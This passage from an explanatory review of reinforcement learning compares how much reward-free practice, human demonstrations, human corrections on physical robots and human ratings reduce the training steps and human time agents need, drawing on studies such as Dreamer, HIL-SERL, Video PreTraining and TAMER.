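The saving begins at the second task, and with four tasks the shared practice needs less than a third as many steps. But this assumes that the scores match and that the separate agents really need all 2 million steps. In general, if practice takes P steps, later training F steps per task and separate training T steps per task, practice saves steps when

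n > P / (T − F).

If separate agents could reach the same score in 500,000 steps, the two approaches would use the same number of steps at five tasks, and practising for the benchmark's four tasks per body would take more steps than it saved. This is plausible because a separate agent matches the pretrained one once it reaches 93.6% of its own final score, which may happen long before its 2 million steps are up.

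Laskin and colleagues assume unlimited reward-free steps when they define success. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a physical robot taking ten steps per second would need more than 55 hours to take 2 million. The calculation also depends on the tasks being related. Preparing for every possible reward is much harder, and in theory can multiply the number of episodes needed by the number of states.

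The benchmark also favours world models, because the body and its surroundings hardly change between practice and task. To test this, Rajeswar and colleagues pretrained agents on the normal walker and quadruped, then added delays, noise and changes in leg length. Mild or moderate changes to the quadruped made the pretrained model's predictions somewhat wrong, but 100,000 frames of further training still gave better results than a Dreamer agent got from 1 million frames on the altered body.

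### From walking to crafting

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards with the same Dreamer agent. On 25 simulated movement tasks, where the agent received readings from its body rather than images, many of the rewards led to scores as high as those of agents trained on the task. This took 1 million steps of practice and no further steps directed at the task. The agent learned to predict task rewards recorded during practice, but these rewards did not affect where it explored or what its world model learned.

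The results were weaker in Craftax Classic, a game where a player gathers materials and makes tools. After 5 million steps of practice, the best agent scored 51% as much as an agent trained on the game's reward. Many of the coverage and skill-discovery rewards were no better than random actions. Craftax requires long chains of steps, such as collecting wood and then stone before making a stone pickaxe, and practice is of limited use if it never reaches the later steps. Images alone don't explain the weaker results, because the walker also did well from images.

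Practice still helped considerably once the agent could train on the task. After 500,000 further steps, the best pretrained agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many. But the pretrained agent took 5.5 million steps including practice, so skipping the practice would have taken fewer steps for this one task. Keller and colleagues did not test a second task in Craftax, but if it were equally hard, the two tasks would take 6 million steps with practice and 6.2 million without, a saving of only about 4%.

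That agent used Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies two measures of novelty, one for the current episode and one for the agent's whole experience. More training inside the world model did not always help. Raising the number of imagined updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the agents' first attempts at Craftax but made them learn less from real steps afterwards. With 500,000 updates, first attempts got no better and later learning got much worse. The policy had probably become too specialized in the parts of the game that its world model already covered.

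### What is left at the end of practice

An agent may visit every room during practice and still end up with a policy that keeps it in one. Under a curiosity reward, a familiar room stops being rewarding, so the agent moves on and can forget how to return. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, 2026) observed this with several older methods in small grid mazes. Their method, ROVER, trains one policy to spread its visits over all the places it can reach.

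In a maze with continuous movement, ROVER's final policy covered 81% of the floor when it learned from images, while a policy trained with a common curiosity reward covered 24%. Random actions covered 76%, so ROVER was only slightly better than no training, and much of its advantage over the older methods came from avoiding their failures. Mazes with several rooms and narrow corridors are a harder test of exploration, and there ROVER helped agents learn to reach distant goals.

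Pratticò and colleagues also measured how the amount of practice grows with maze size. ROVER needed 2,800 steps in a maze with 43 positions and 10,800 in the largest maze, which had 153. Across the five mazes they tried, it needed 63–74 steps per position. They treat this as the practice needed per task, since any position could become a goal. That is fair only if the agent later learns to reach all of them. An agent with a single goal in the largest maze still needs all 10,800 steps of practice.

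When the reward rose steadily as the agent approached the goal, which made exploration easy, ROVER's reward-free practice brought no significant gain if the agent knew its exact position. With the same reward, practice still sped up learning from images, probably because the agent had already learned to interpret them.

### Policies for rewards nobody has specified yet

A behavioural foundation model goes further by preparing many policies at once. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it as an agent that trains without rewards and can then produce nearly optimal policies for a wide range of rewards zero-shot, meaning without more learning or planning.

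Most of these models predict which states the agent will visit. In the forward-backward method, a list of numbers z selects a policy. A forward network F describes where that policy leads after action a in state s, and a backward network B describes each possible destination s′. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how often the policy will later visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data, with later visits counting for less. When somebody supplies a reward r, the agent computes it for N stored states and sets

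z = (1/N) Σ r(s_i) B(s_i).

The total future reward of an action is then approximately F(s, a, z) · z.

Suppose the agent has stored two states, standing with B = (1, 0) and lying down with B = (0, 1). A reward of 1 for standing and 0 for lying down gives z = (0.5, 0). If F is (8, 1) for straightening the legs and (2, 7) for relaxing them, the estimated rewards are 4 and 1, so the agent straightens its legs. The agent works this out without taking any new steps in the environment. But it needs a reward for every stored state, which a program can easily supply but would be tedious for a person.

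The formula can fail for rewards that z is too short to represent. The usual calculation fits the reward as closely as possible across all stored states, but *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this can leave the highest rewards inaccurate, and those matter most for choosing a policy. Tuning z for each task helps, and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) cites an earlier method that improved on zero-shot performance by 10–40% this way.

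### Humanoid robots

Exploration becomes much harder with a humanoid body, because most unfamiliar movements end in a fall. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore added recordings of human movement to practice without task rewards. A discriminator compares the agent's movements with the recordings, and the agent earns extra reward for resembling them. The recordings contain only body positions, with no motor commands or task labels. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, could follow movements, reach poses and pursue new rewards in simulation, and it performed competitively with methods trained for each task. It was weaker on movements unlike the recordings, and it did not handle objects or navigation.

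In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a physical robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. They trained its policy in thousands of parallel simulations, varying masses, friction and sensor noise so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot. The robot could then follow movements, reach poses and pursue new rewards without further training. This saves many steps on the physical robot, although it required a great deal of simulated practice.

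Adapting the method to real hardware lowered its scores. In simulation, a version with full information about the body and no variation in physics averaged 299 points on reward tasks. The version suitable for the robot, tested with varied physics, averaged 222, and 207 in a different simulator. Li and colleagues could improve poor results on particular movements by searching for a better z over a few simulated episodes.

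*P-BFM* (2026) extends such models to uneven ground by giving the policy terrain perception, while z specifies what the robot should do. Exploration is still a weak point, and *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that researchers had not properly analysed how forward-backward models should explore to learn more efficiently.

BFM-Zero also relied on human input. Its practice data included 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, to show the robot what useful movement looks like. The researchers also wrote penalties for unsafe behaviour such as pushing joints to their limits. The same recordings can serve many later tasks, so the human effort per task may be small.

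## How much do human demonstrations save?

Demonstrations save the most steps when an agent exploring at random would almost never find a reward. Without them, the agent may not learn the task at all. When the agent can find rewards by itself, demonstrations still speed up learning, often making it several times faster. The agent can copy the demonstrations before it starts to practise, keep them in its replay buffer, or begin its episodes partway through them.

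### Copying, replaying and starting partway

Copying human demonstrations first, which is called behaviour cloning, gives the agent a policy that sometimes succeeds, so its early attempts produce rewards to learn from. Practising afterwards lets the agent learn to recover from mistakes that lead to situations the demonstrations don't cover.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, or DQfD, starts with copying but also keeps the recordings. As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains, DQfD stores them in the replay buffer permanently and draws them more often than it otherwise would. This prevents the few successful episodes from disappearing among thousands of failures. The agent minimises

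L = L_TD + λ₁L_N + λ₂L_E + λ₃‖θ‖².

L_TD is the error in the usual one-step estimate of future reward. L_N is the error in an estimate that uses the next N rewards, which passes credit back to earlier actions faster. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and the λs set how much each term counts.

L_E applies only to demonstrated steps and deals with actions the person never tried. Suppose a recording shows that jumping leads to 5 points. The network has no data on walking left from the same spot and might estimate that it leads to 8. L_E pushes the estimates for all other actions below the estimate for the demonstrated one by a set margin, so the agent initially favors jumping.

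In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), DQfD scored higher than a strong version of DQN in 41 of 42 Atari games over the first million steps. The DQN agent needed an average of 83 million steps, or about 64 days of continuous play, to catch up.

RLPD, introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), uses a simpler rule: half of each training batch comes from earlier data, such as demonstrations, and half from the agent's own experience. If an agent has 10,000 demonstrated steps and a million of its own, sampling evenly from all of them would make demonstrations only about 1% of each batch, whereas RLPD keeps them at 50%. RLPD also makes many updates per environment step and normalises the layers of the network that estimates future reward, which helps keep the estimates from diverging. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots,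 builds on RLPD because RLPD learns from few steps and can easily add earlier data.

RLPD did up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods across a range of benchmarks. The exact share of earlier data matters little. Lowering it to 25% slightly raised the final score on one simulated walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent where rewards were rare. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises drawing steps at random within each half, because this ignores how useful each stored step is to the current policy, and proposes choosing them actively.

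Starting an agent partway through a recorded demonstration shortens its search for a reward. The standard example of a game where this helps is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb ladders, time jumps and avoid a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. Random play scores 0. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists scores after 200 million frames. MuZero, which plans in a learned model, also scored 0. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 without demonstrations, so an agent can learn to score without them, but the human reference score was 4,753.

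*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) starts episodes near the end of the demonstration, where a reward is close. As the agent improves, the starting point moves back towards the beginning. An earlier method also started episodes from demonstrated states but did not move the starting point back gradually, which the 2018 paper found vital to benefiting from the demonstration at all.

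On the ten-step combination lock, moving the starting position back one step adds one unknown press, which takes two random tries on average to find. An agent that remembers the later presses would need about 20 episodes instead of 1,024. It would only need to start from the positions the person reached, without seeing which buttons the person pressed. Restoring those positions is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

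### Three ways to get a diamond in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond has to chop wood, craft a series of tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Researchers have trained agents to get diamonds with very different amounts of human help.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, wanted to learn from online gameplay videos, which don't show the player's key presses. They paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model to infer a player's actions from the frames before and after. This is easier than choosing the next action, because the later frames show what the action did. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly, and the researchers used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online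 video.

They then trained an agent to copy those videos and trained it further on a subset showing the first few minutes of new games. Finally, they let it practise with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 15% for human players pursuing the same goal.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) write in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that, to their knowledge, DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. It received a point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond.

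In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded play from the people Baker and colleagues had hired. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first copied relevant parts of the recordings and then trained only inside the world model, with no live practice.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play with recorded actions | 1,962 hours | None | 2,541 hours |
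| Human play on video only | About 70,000 hours | None | None |
| Live environment steps | 16.8 billion | 100 million | None |
| Compute | Copying: 720 GPUs for 9 days; practice: 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for 6 days | 1 GPU for 8.9 days | 256–1,024 TPUs, duration not stated |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with ready-made crafting actions | Mouse and keyboard |
| Breaking blocks | Normal | Altered to avoid long key presses | Normal |
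| Episode length | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The 720 GPUs trained the largest copying model, while the agent that practised used a version about half its size.

Video PreTraining used 168 times as many live steps as DreamerV3 in the table, but its agent also faced a much harder task, so the difference doesn't show that demonstrations made learning slower. With normal controls, collecting one log means holding the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would manage this about once in 2^60 tries, or roughly a quintillion. DreamerV3's altered block-breaking removes most of this difficulty, and its agent crafts items without dragging them around a menu. It also receives a list of the items it is carrying, which the other two agents have to read from the screen.

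Comparisons within each study are more informative. When Baker and colleagues started the same reinforcement learning from a random policy, the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent first trained to copy the general videos learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron. Only the agent that had also copied early-game play found diamonds. At least within the available training budget, the agent needed demonstrations to learn this task.

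While the agent learned to chop wood, it could also forget skills it had copied, such as smelting, that had not yet earned a reward. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised it for moving away from the copied policy. Without the penalty, it learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

In Dreamer 4, practice also improved results beyond copying alone. The full agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and copied the same recordings. The full agent obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 test episodes (0.7%).

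Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than the version of Video PreTraining that learned only by imitation. That figure is based on all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found online. Baker and colleagues trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

Most of the human play may not need recorded actions. Baker and colleagues found little further gain beyond 100 hours of labelled play, and estimate that $2,000 worth could have replaced the roughly $40,000 worth they used. Dreamer 4's world model was trained on 2,541 hours of play, and giving it the actions for only 100 of those hours improved its predictions of their effects by more than 80% as much as giving it all the actions did. People still had to play the other hours, but researchers can use existing gameplay videos for those.

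DreamerV3's 100 million steps of live practice take about 1,400 hours at 20 steps per second, less than the play people recorded for either of the other agents. A laboratory with a fast simulator and simple controls might therefore prefer to let the agent practise alone. But a robot taking ten steps per second would need 116 days to complete the same number of steps.

### Counting demonstrations as steps

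Many studies report how many steps an agent needs after receiving demonstrations, but leave the demonstrations out of the count. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) includes them. It studies PPO, a widely used on-policy method that, like Dreamer, trains a policy network (the actor) and a critic that estimates future reward.

Usually only the actor (the part that chooses actions) learns from demonstrations, so the critic (the part that predicts rewards) is untrained when practice begins. Its poor estimates can reinforce the wrong actions and make the actor lose what it learned from the demonstrations. On two simulated walking robots, the agent's score fell below the demonstrator's during the first 200,000 steps of practice. Before starting ordinary practice, Kernbach and colleagues therefore ran the copied policy for some trial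 episodes and trained the critic to predict the rewards that followed.

The table shows the total steps needed to reach a target score on three of the 15 simulated tasks. The last column adds demonstration, trial and practice steps, in that order.

| Task | No pretraining | Actor only | Actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 588,000 | 87,000 | 1,000 + 19,900 + 10,000 = 30,900 |
| Humanoid standing up | 405,000 | 66,000 | 1,000 + 2,600 + 65,000 = 68,600 |
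| Robot arm sliding a puck | Not reached in 1 million | 110,000 | 50,000 + 1,000 + 40,000 = 91,000 |

On the six tasks where PPO reached the target without pretraining, pretraining both the actor and the critic cut total steps by an average of 86.1%. On the other nine, PPO without pretraining did not reach the target within a million steps, so the saving there is at least as striking but can't be calculated exactly. Compared with pretraining only the actor, pretraining both saved an average of 30.9% across all 15 tasks.

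On 12 tasks, adding some trial steps reduced the total, but beyond a certain number, adding more had no further benefit. On the other three tasks, adding none worked best. Kernbach and colleagues have no general way to predict the right number, so a laboratory would have to use extra steps to find it.

Counting demonstrations hardly changes the result for the hopping robot, but on the puck task they make up more than half of the total. The demonstrators were programs that had already learned each task to 65% of the target score, and the table omits the steps this took. With human demonstrators, the equivalent omission would be the time a person needs to learn to operate the robot.

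### Do demonstrations limit the final skill?

In an arm-reaching task from Kernbach and colleagues, copying alone levelled off at about 65% of the target score. Critics often object that demonstrations limit an agent to its teacher's level in this way. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data may impose such a limit, and their Go programs are the best-known evidence for it.

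The original AlphaGo first trained on 30 million moves by expert players, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. It then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned entirely from self-play.

| Program | Human games used | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Several months | Beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 |
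| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Not stated | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 3 days, 4.9 million games | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | No | 40 days, 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Silver and Hassabis (2017) say AlphaGo Zero is strong because it is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. But the program also changed in other ways, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. In tests on the same set of games, switching to a newer type of network and merging two networks into one each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and type of network, but it also used hand-designed board features.

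Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict expert moves. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that copying alone limits how well an agent can play. It doesn't show that the limit remains once the agent starts to practise, and AlphaGo Lee had already beaten a champion after learning from human games.

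Other agents have outperformed their demonstrators. DQfD beat the best demonstration it received in 14 of 42 Atari games. Kernbach and colleagues' agents reached the target on all 15 tasks, although their demonstrators had stopped at 65% of it. An agent could still stay too close to human habits if training kept rewarding it for resembling the demonstrations. Baker and colleagues reduced this risk by gradually weakening their penalty to about 14% of its original strength by the end of practice.

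Self-play also has requirements that few tasks meet. The rules of Go specify exactly what each move does and who has won, so a program can simulate games perfectly. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If each game lasted 200 moves, playing its 4.9 million games one after another would have taken more than 12 years. The program finished them in three days only because it could play many at once.

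A robot has no such simulator for the objects in front of it. It could learn one from recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, but a learned simulator is far less reliable than the rules of Go. A human player completed 14 of 16 test tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, but the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

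## How much do human corrections save on real robots?

A physical robot can learn a task in an hour or two with human corrections, but would make almost no progress in that time without them. The corrections save much less human time than robot time, because a person usually has to watch the whole training run, ready to take over.

### What a correction adds

Training a physical robot takes longer than the step count suggests. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training an arm to whip one block out of a Jenga tower. Each attempt lasted 20 steps, or two seconds. The full run of 10,000 steps therefore comprised 500 attempts and about 17 minutes of movement, but training took an hour and a quarter. A person had to reset the tower and judge the result after each attempt.

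The robot also has to explore without breaking anything or wearing out its hardware. Its early actions are partly random, so the researchers limited how hard the arm could press on delicate parts.

A correction rescues an attempt that is likely to fail. Suppose a robot arm has to push a memory module into a slot but jams it against the edge. Without help, the arm might keep pushing until time runs out and earn no reward. A person can take over with a hand controller, lift the module, straighten it and let the robot continue. This also gives the robot data on how to recover from its mistake.

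### HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues built their system, HIL-SERL, around such corrections. For each task, an operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot through successes and failures. A network trained on images from this session recognises success, usually with more than 95% accuracy, and supplies the reward. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

The robot then practises at ten steps per second while the operator watches. Corrections are long at first and become shorter and rarer as the robot improves. The system adds the operator's steps to both the demonstration data and the robot's own experience. As in RLPD, half of each training batch comes from the demonstration data.

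The learner is off-policy, so it doesn't have to copy the operator's corrections and can choose any action that leads to success sooner. The operator still has to be careful with long takeovers, because those that end in success can make the robot overestimate how well it is doing.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks, though the true failure rate on any one task could still be as high as about 3%. The table compares it with HG-DAgger on seven of those tasks. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the operator decides when to take over and the robot copies the corrections.

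| Task | Steps | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 32,000 | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 21,000 | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 50,000 | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 28,000 | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 36,000 | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
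| Pass an object between two arms | 43,000 | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 108,000 | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Imitation's success rate averaged 49.7% across all 12 tasks. HIL-SERL's was about 50 percentage points higher, a relative improvement of 101%. HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times as fast, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt instead of 9.6. Imitation copies the operator's hesitations, whereas reinforcement learning favours earlier rewards. With the discount factor of 0.97 used on several tasks, a success after 5.4 seconds is worth about 3.6 times as much as one after 9.6.

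On ten tasks, both methods had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of human correction. For the Jenga task and flipping an object in a pan, where it is impractical for a person to take over, the comparison was instead with plain copying of 50 and 200 demonstrations.

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of corrections by removing them on three tasks and providing 200 demonstrations instead of about 20. Success fell to 48% for the memory module and 0% for the dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks. Corrections therefore mattered most for tasks that require constant adjustment during contact.

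### Later tests of HIL-SERL

Other laboratories have used HIL-SERL as a baseline, and it has rarely performed as well in their experiments. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) freezes a policy copied from demonstrations and trains a second network to adjust the policy's actions. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful human behaviour to guide the robot's value estimates. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates many of the takeovers, and *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates nearly all of them. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* introduces PACT, which changes how the robot assigns credit after a correction.

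| Study | Tasks | Average success of HIL-SERL | Average success of the study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 12 | 100% | The same method |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | 84% | 90% |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 81% | 88% |
| *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* | 5 | 58% | 83% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 5 | 56% | 97% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | 5% | 96% |

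The tasks differ, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Training time also matters. Iavorskaia and colleagues found that HIL-SERL scored 0% on routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in, with either two or three cameras. But they allowed only 45 minutes of training, or at most 18,900 steps at their robot's speed, and the original study used more than that on ten of its 12 tasks. Short training can't explain every low score, since HIL-SERL reached only 10% on PACT's assembly task after 143 minutes.

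In the tests by Luo, Wang and colleagues, HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, for example by 87% to 17% at pushing a block into position. This reverses the original result, so whether reinforcement learning beats imitation seems to depend heavily on the setup.

Corrections alone don't guarantee fast learning either. When Iavorskaia and colleagues combined corrections with a frozen policy in the simplest way, the robot reached at most 24% on any task. Their full method reached 88–100%. A similar method with 100 demonstrations and no corrections reached at most 4%.

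### How good are people's corrections?

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, then used a program that had already learned each task to estimate the value of every action. By this estimate, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% by chance. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

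Corrections were also worse than demonstrations. A typical corrective action left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from success as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for a demonstrated action. This may be partly because takeovers start in awkward positions, where the program's estimates may also be less reliable. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than after a single bad action.

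Copying human corrections too closely is risky when the corrections are poor. Iavorskaia and colleagues found that copying was essential early in training. With it, success at putting a peg in a hole was 100% after eight minutes, compared with 20% after 30 minutes without it. But when Luo, Wang and colleagues added a permanent penalty for departing from human-like actions, success at routing two cables was 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. They ran each version only once. Copying probably helps a robot get its first successes but later limits its improvement.

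The Q-OIL method gives the robot a small bonus for corrected steps, which encourages it to explore where the person led it. The bonus matters less as corrections become rarer, so the task reward determines the final behaviour. On three real-robot tasks, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

Corrections can also give a robot credit for its mistakes. If the robot tilts a module and a person straightens and inserts it, the attempt counts as a success, and the usual update passes some of the credit back to the tilt. PACT therefore lowers the estimated value of steps where progress fell before a takeover. Res-HIL penalizes the three actions before a takeover. Without that penalty, the success rate on the peg task was still at 92% after 30 minutes.

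### Human minutes per task

For HIL-SERL, preparation takes about ten minutes if each demonstration lasts ten seconds, not counting resets. The operator then watches for one to two and a half hours on most tasks, but holds the controller for only part of that time. Multiplying the training times in PACT by the shares of human-controlled steps gives an average of about 40 minutes of human control per task for HIL-SERL and 24 for PACT, a reduction of 41%. Total training time fell by only 22%, from 81 to 63 minutes, and is the better measure if the operator can't leave.

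Iavorskaia and colleagues report how long it took to record 100 demonstrations, so we can compare their method with simply recording more. In the table, we assume that 20 demonstrations take a fifth as long and that the operator watches all the training.

| Task | 100 demonstrations, no corrections | 20 demonstrations and 10 minutes of training | 20 demonstrations and full training |
|---|---|---|---|
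| Peg, easy version | 30 min: 84% | 16 min: 100% | 26 min: 100% |
| Peg, hard version | 30 min: 60% | 16 min: 64% | 51 min: 96% |
| Vent cover | 45 min: 80% | 19 min: 50% | 54 min: 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 60 min: 80% | 22 min: 66% | 57 min: 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 60 min: 92% | 22 min: 92% | 57 min: 100% |

On three of the five tasks, corrections matched or beat the extra demonstrations while taking at most slightly more than half the human time. On the other two, the vent cover and the two-camera cable task, both methods took about the same human time, but corrections made the robot more reliable. Human time fell far less than the number of recorded demonstrations, which dropped from 100 to 20.

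### Correcting large pretrained models

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Even with broad pretraining, such models can struggle with precise work. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned one, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on 20 demonstrations per task. The fine-tuned model picked up an eggplant in 95% of attempts but inserted a memory module in only 10%. HIL-SERL, which trained a separate policy with human corrections, succeeded in 90% of attempts with the eggplant and 85% with the memory module.

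Corrections can also improve a pretrained model's performance. Teegavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 25 demonstrations per task, froze it, and trained a small network to adjust the movements it produced. A supervisor could take over the robot's two arms by moving a matching pair of control arms, and the small network learned from these corrections.

| Task | Method | Full task completed | Steps under human control |
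|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Reinforcement learning plus copying | 0% | 25.2% |
| | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Reinforcement learning plus copying | 30% | 23.8% |
| | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |

Both methods greatly improved the model's performance on the first part of each task, such as picking up the bottle. The coffee results come from only ten attempts per method, so the difference there is four successes. Freezing the large model keeps training small, but the corrections then improve one task at a time rather than the model's general ability. Teegavarapu and colleagues also cite Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from 2025, as a model that learns from experience and people's corrections.

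### Can one person supervise many robots?

In Deng and colleagues' tests, a person controlled the robot for 34.3% of steps with HIL-SERL and 14.6% with UniIntervene, a reduction of 57%. UniIntervene estimates the robot's progress. When progress stalls, it looks up a similar failure in a memory of past corrections and steers the robot towards a state that led to success. The success rate rose from 81% to 88% (the reported 8.6% gain is relative), but with 20 test attempts per task, that difference could easily be luck.

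If two robots each independently needed help 34.3% of the time, both would need it at once about 12% of the time. If each needed help 14.6% of the time, this would fall to 2%. Lin and colleagues cut human control to 0.77% of steps. At that rate, one person looking after ten robots would rarely have two needing help at once.

Despite the low figure, automated or human help controlled 56% of steps during training. Almost all of this help came from two automatic helpers. One steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and the other is a program that plans the task from estimated object positions. Removing the planning program reduced success to 0% on both tasks where this was tested. Preparing such a program can take human work that the 0.77% doesn't include.

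The share of human control also varies between studies. On a whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of training in Deng and colleagues' study and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues', although both studies came from the same university and used the same type of arm. Robots also need more help early in training, so a person supervising several would have to stagger their starts.

A person supervising several robots also needs to know which one to attend to. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts takeovers from stalled progress. It flagged 61% of the moments when people intervened, but people had intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. As an alarm, it would often call the supervisor to a robot that people would have left alone.

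None of these experiments had one person train several robots at once, and the need to reset the workspace may limit this more than the need for corrections. Training on HIL-SERL's timing-belt task took 108,000 steps in attempts of at most 200 steps, so a person had to reset the task at least 540 times in six hours, or at least once every 40 seconds on average. Unless a robot can reset its own workspace, its supervisor has little time for a second robot, even if the first needs few corrections.

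## How much do human ratings and comparisons save?

A person can often teach an agent a task in an hour or less by rating or comparing its behaviour, even if the person could neither perform nor program the task. This mainly reduces the number of human judgements needed, because a reward model can score the steps that nobody looked at. The agent usually needs about as many steps as it would with a programmed reward, and needs fewer only when people's judgements guide it better than that reward does.

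### Live ratings

TAMER, from Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), is a simple way to learn from ratings. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of its latest move or another to disapprove. The agent trains a model Ĥ to predict these ratings, and in each state s it takes the action a with the highest predicted rating Ĥ(s, a).

Unlike Q-learning, TAMER doesn't add up future rewards. A person who disapproves of a Tetris move has usually considered how it will affect the rest of the game, so the agent doesn't need to work out which earlier moves caused a loss. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes TAMER as replacing the task reward rather than adding to it.

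Nine people trained Tetris agents for the TAMER paper, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Their instructions, which are on the paper's supplemental site, gave the expected time as about ten minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. The table compares their agents with three that learned from the game's score.

| Tetris agent | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
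|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR, which estimates future reward | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| CE+RL, which searches for good policies | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The human-trained agents learned far faster, but the last two agents eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

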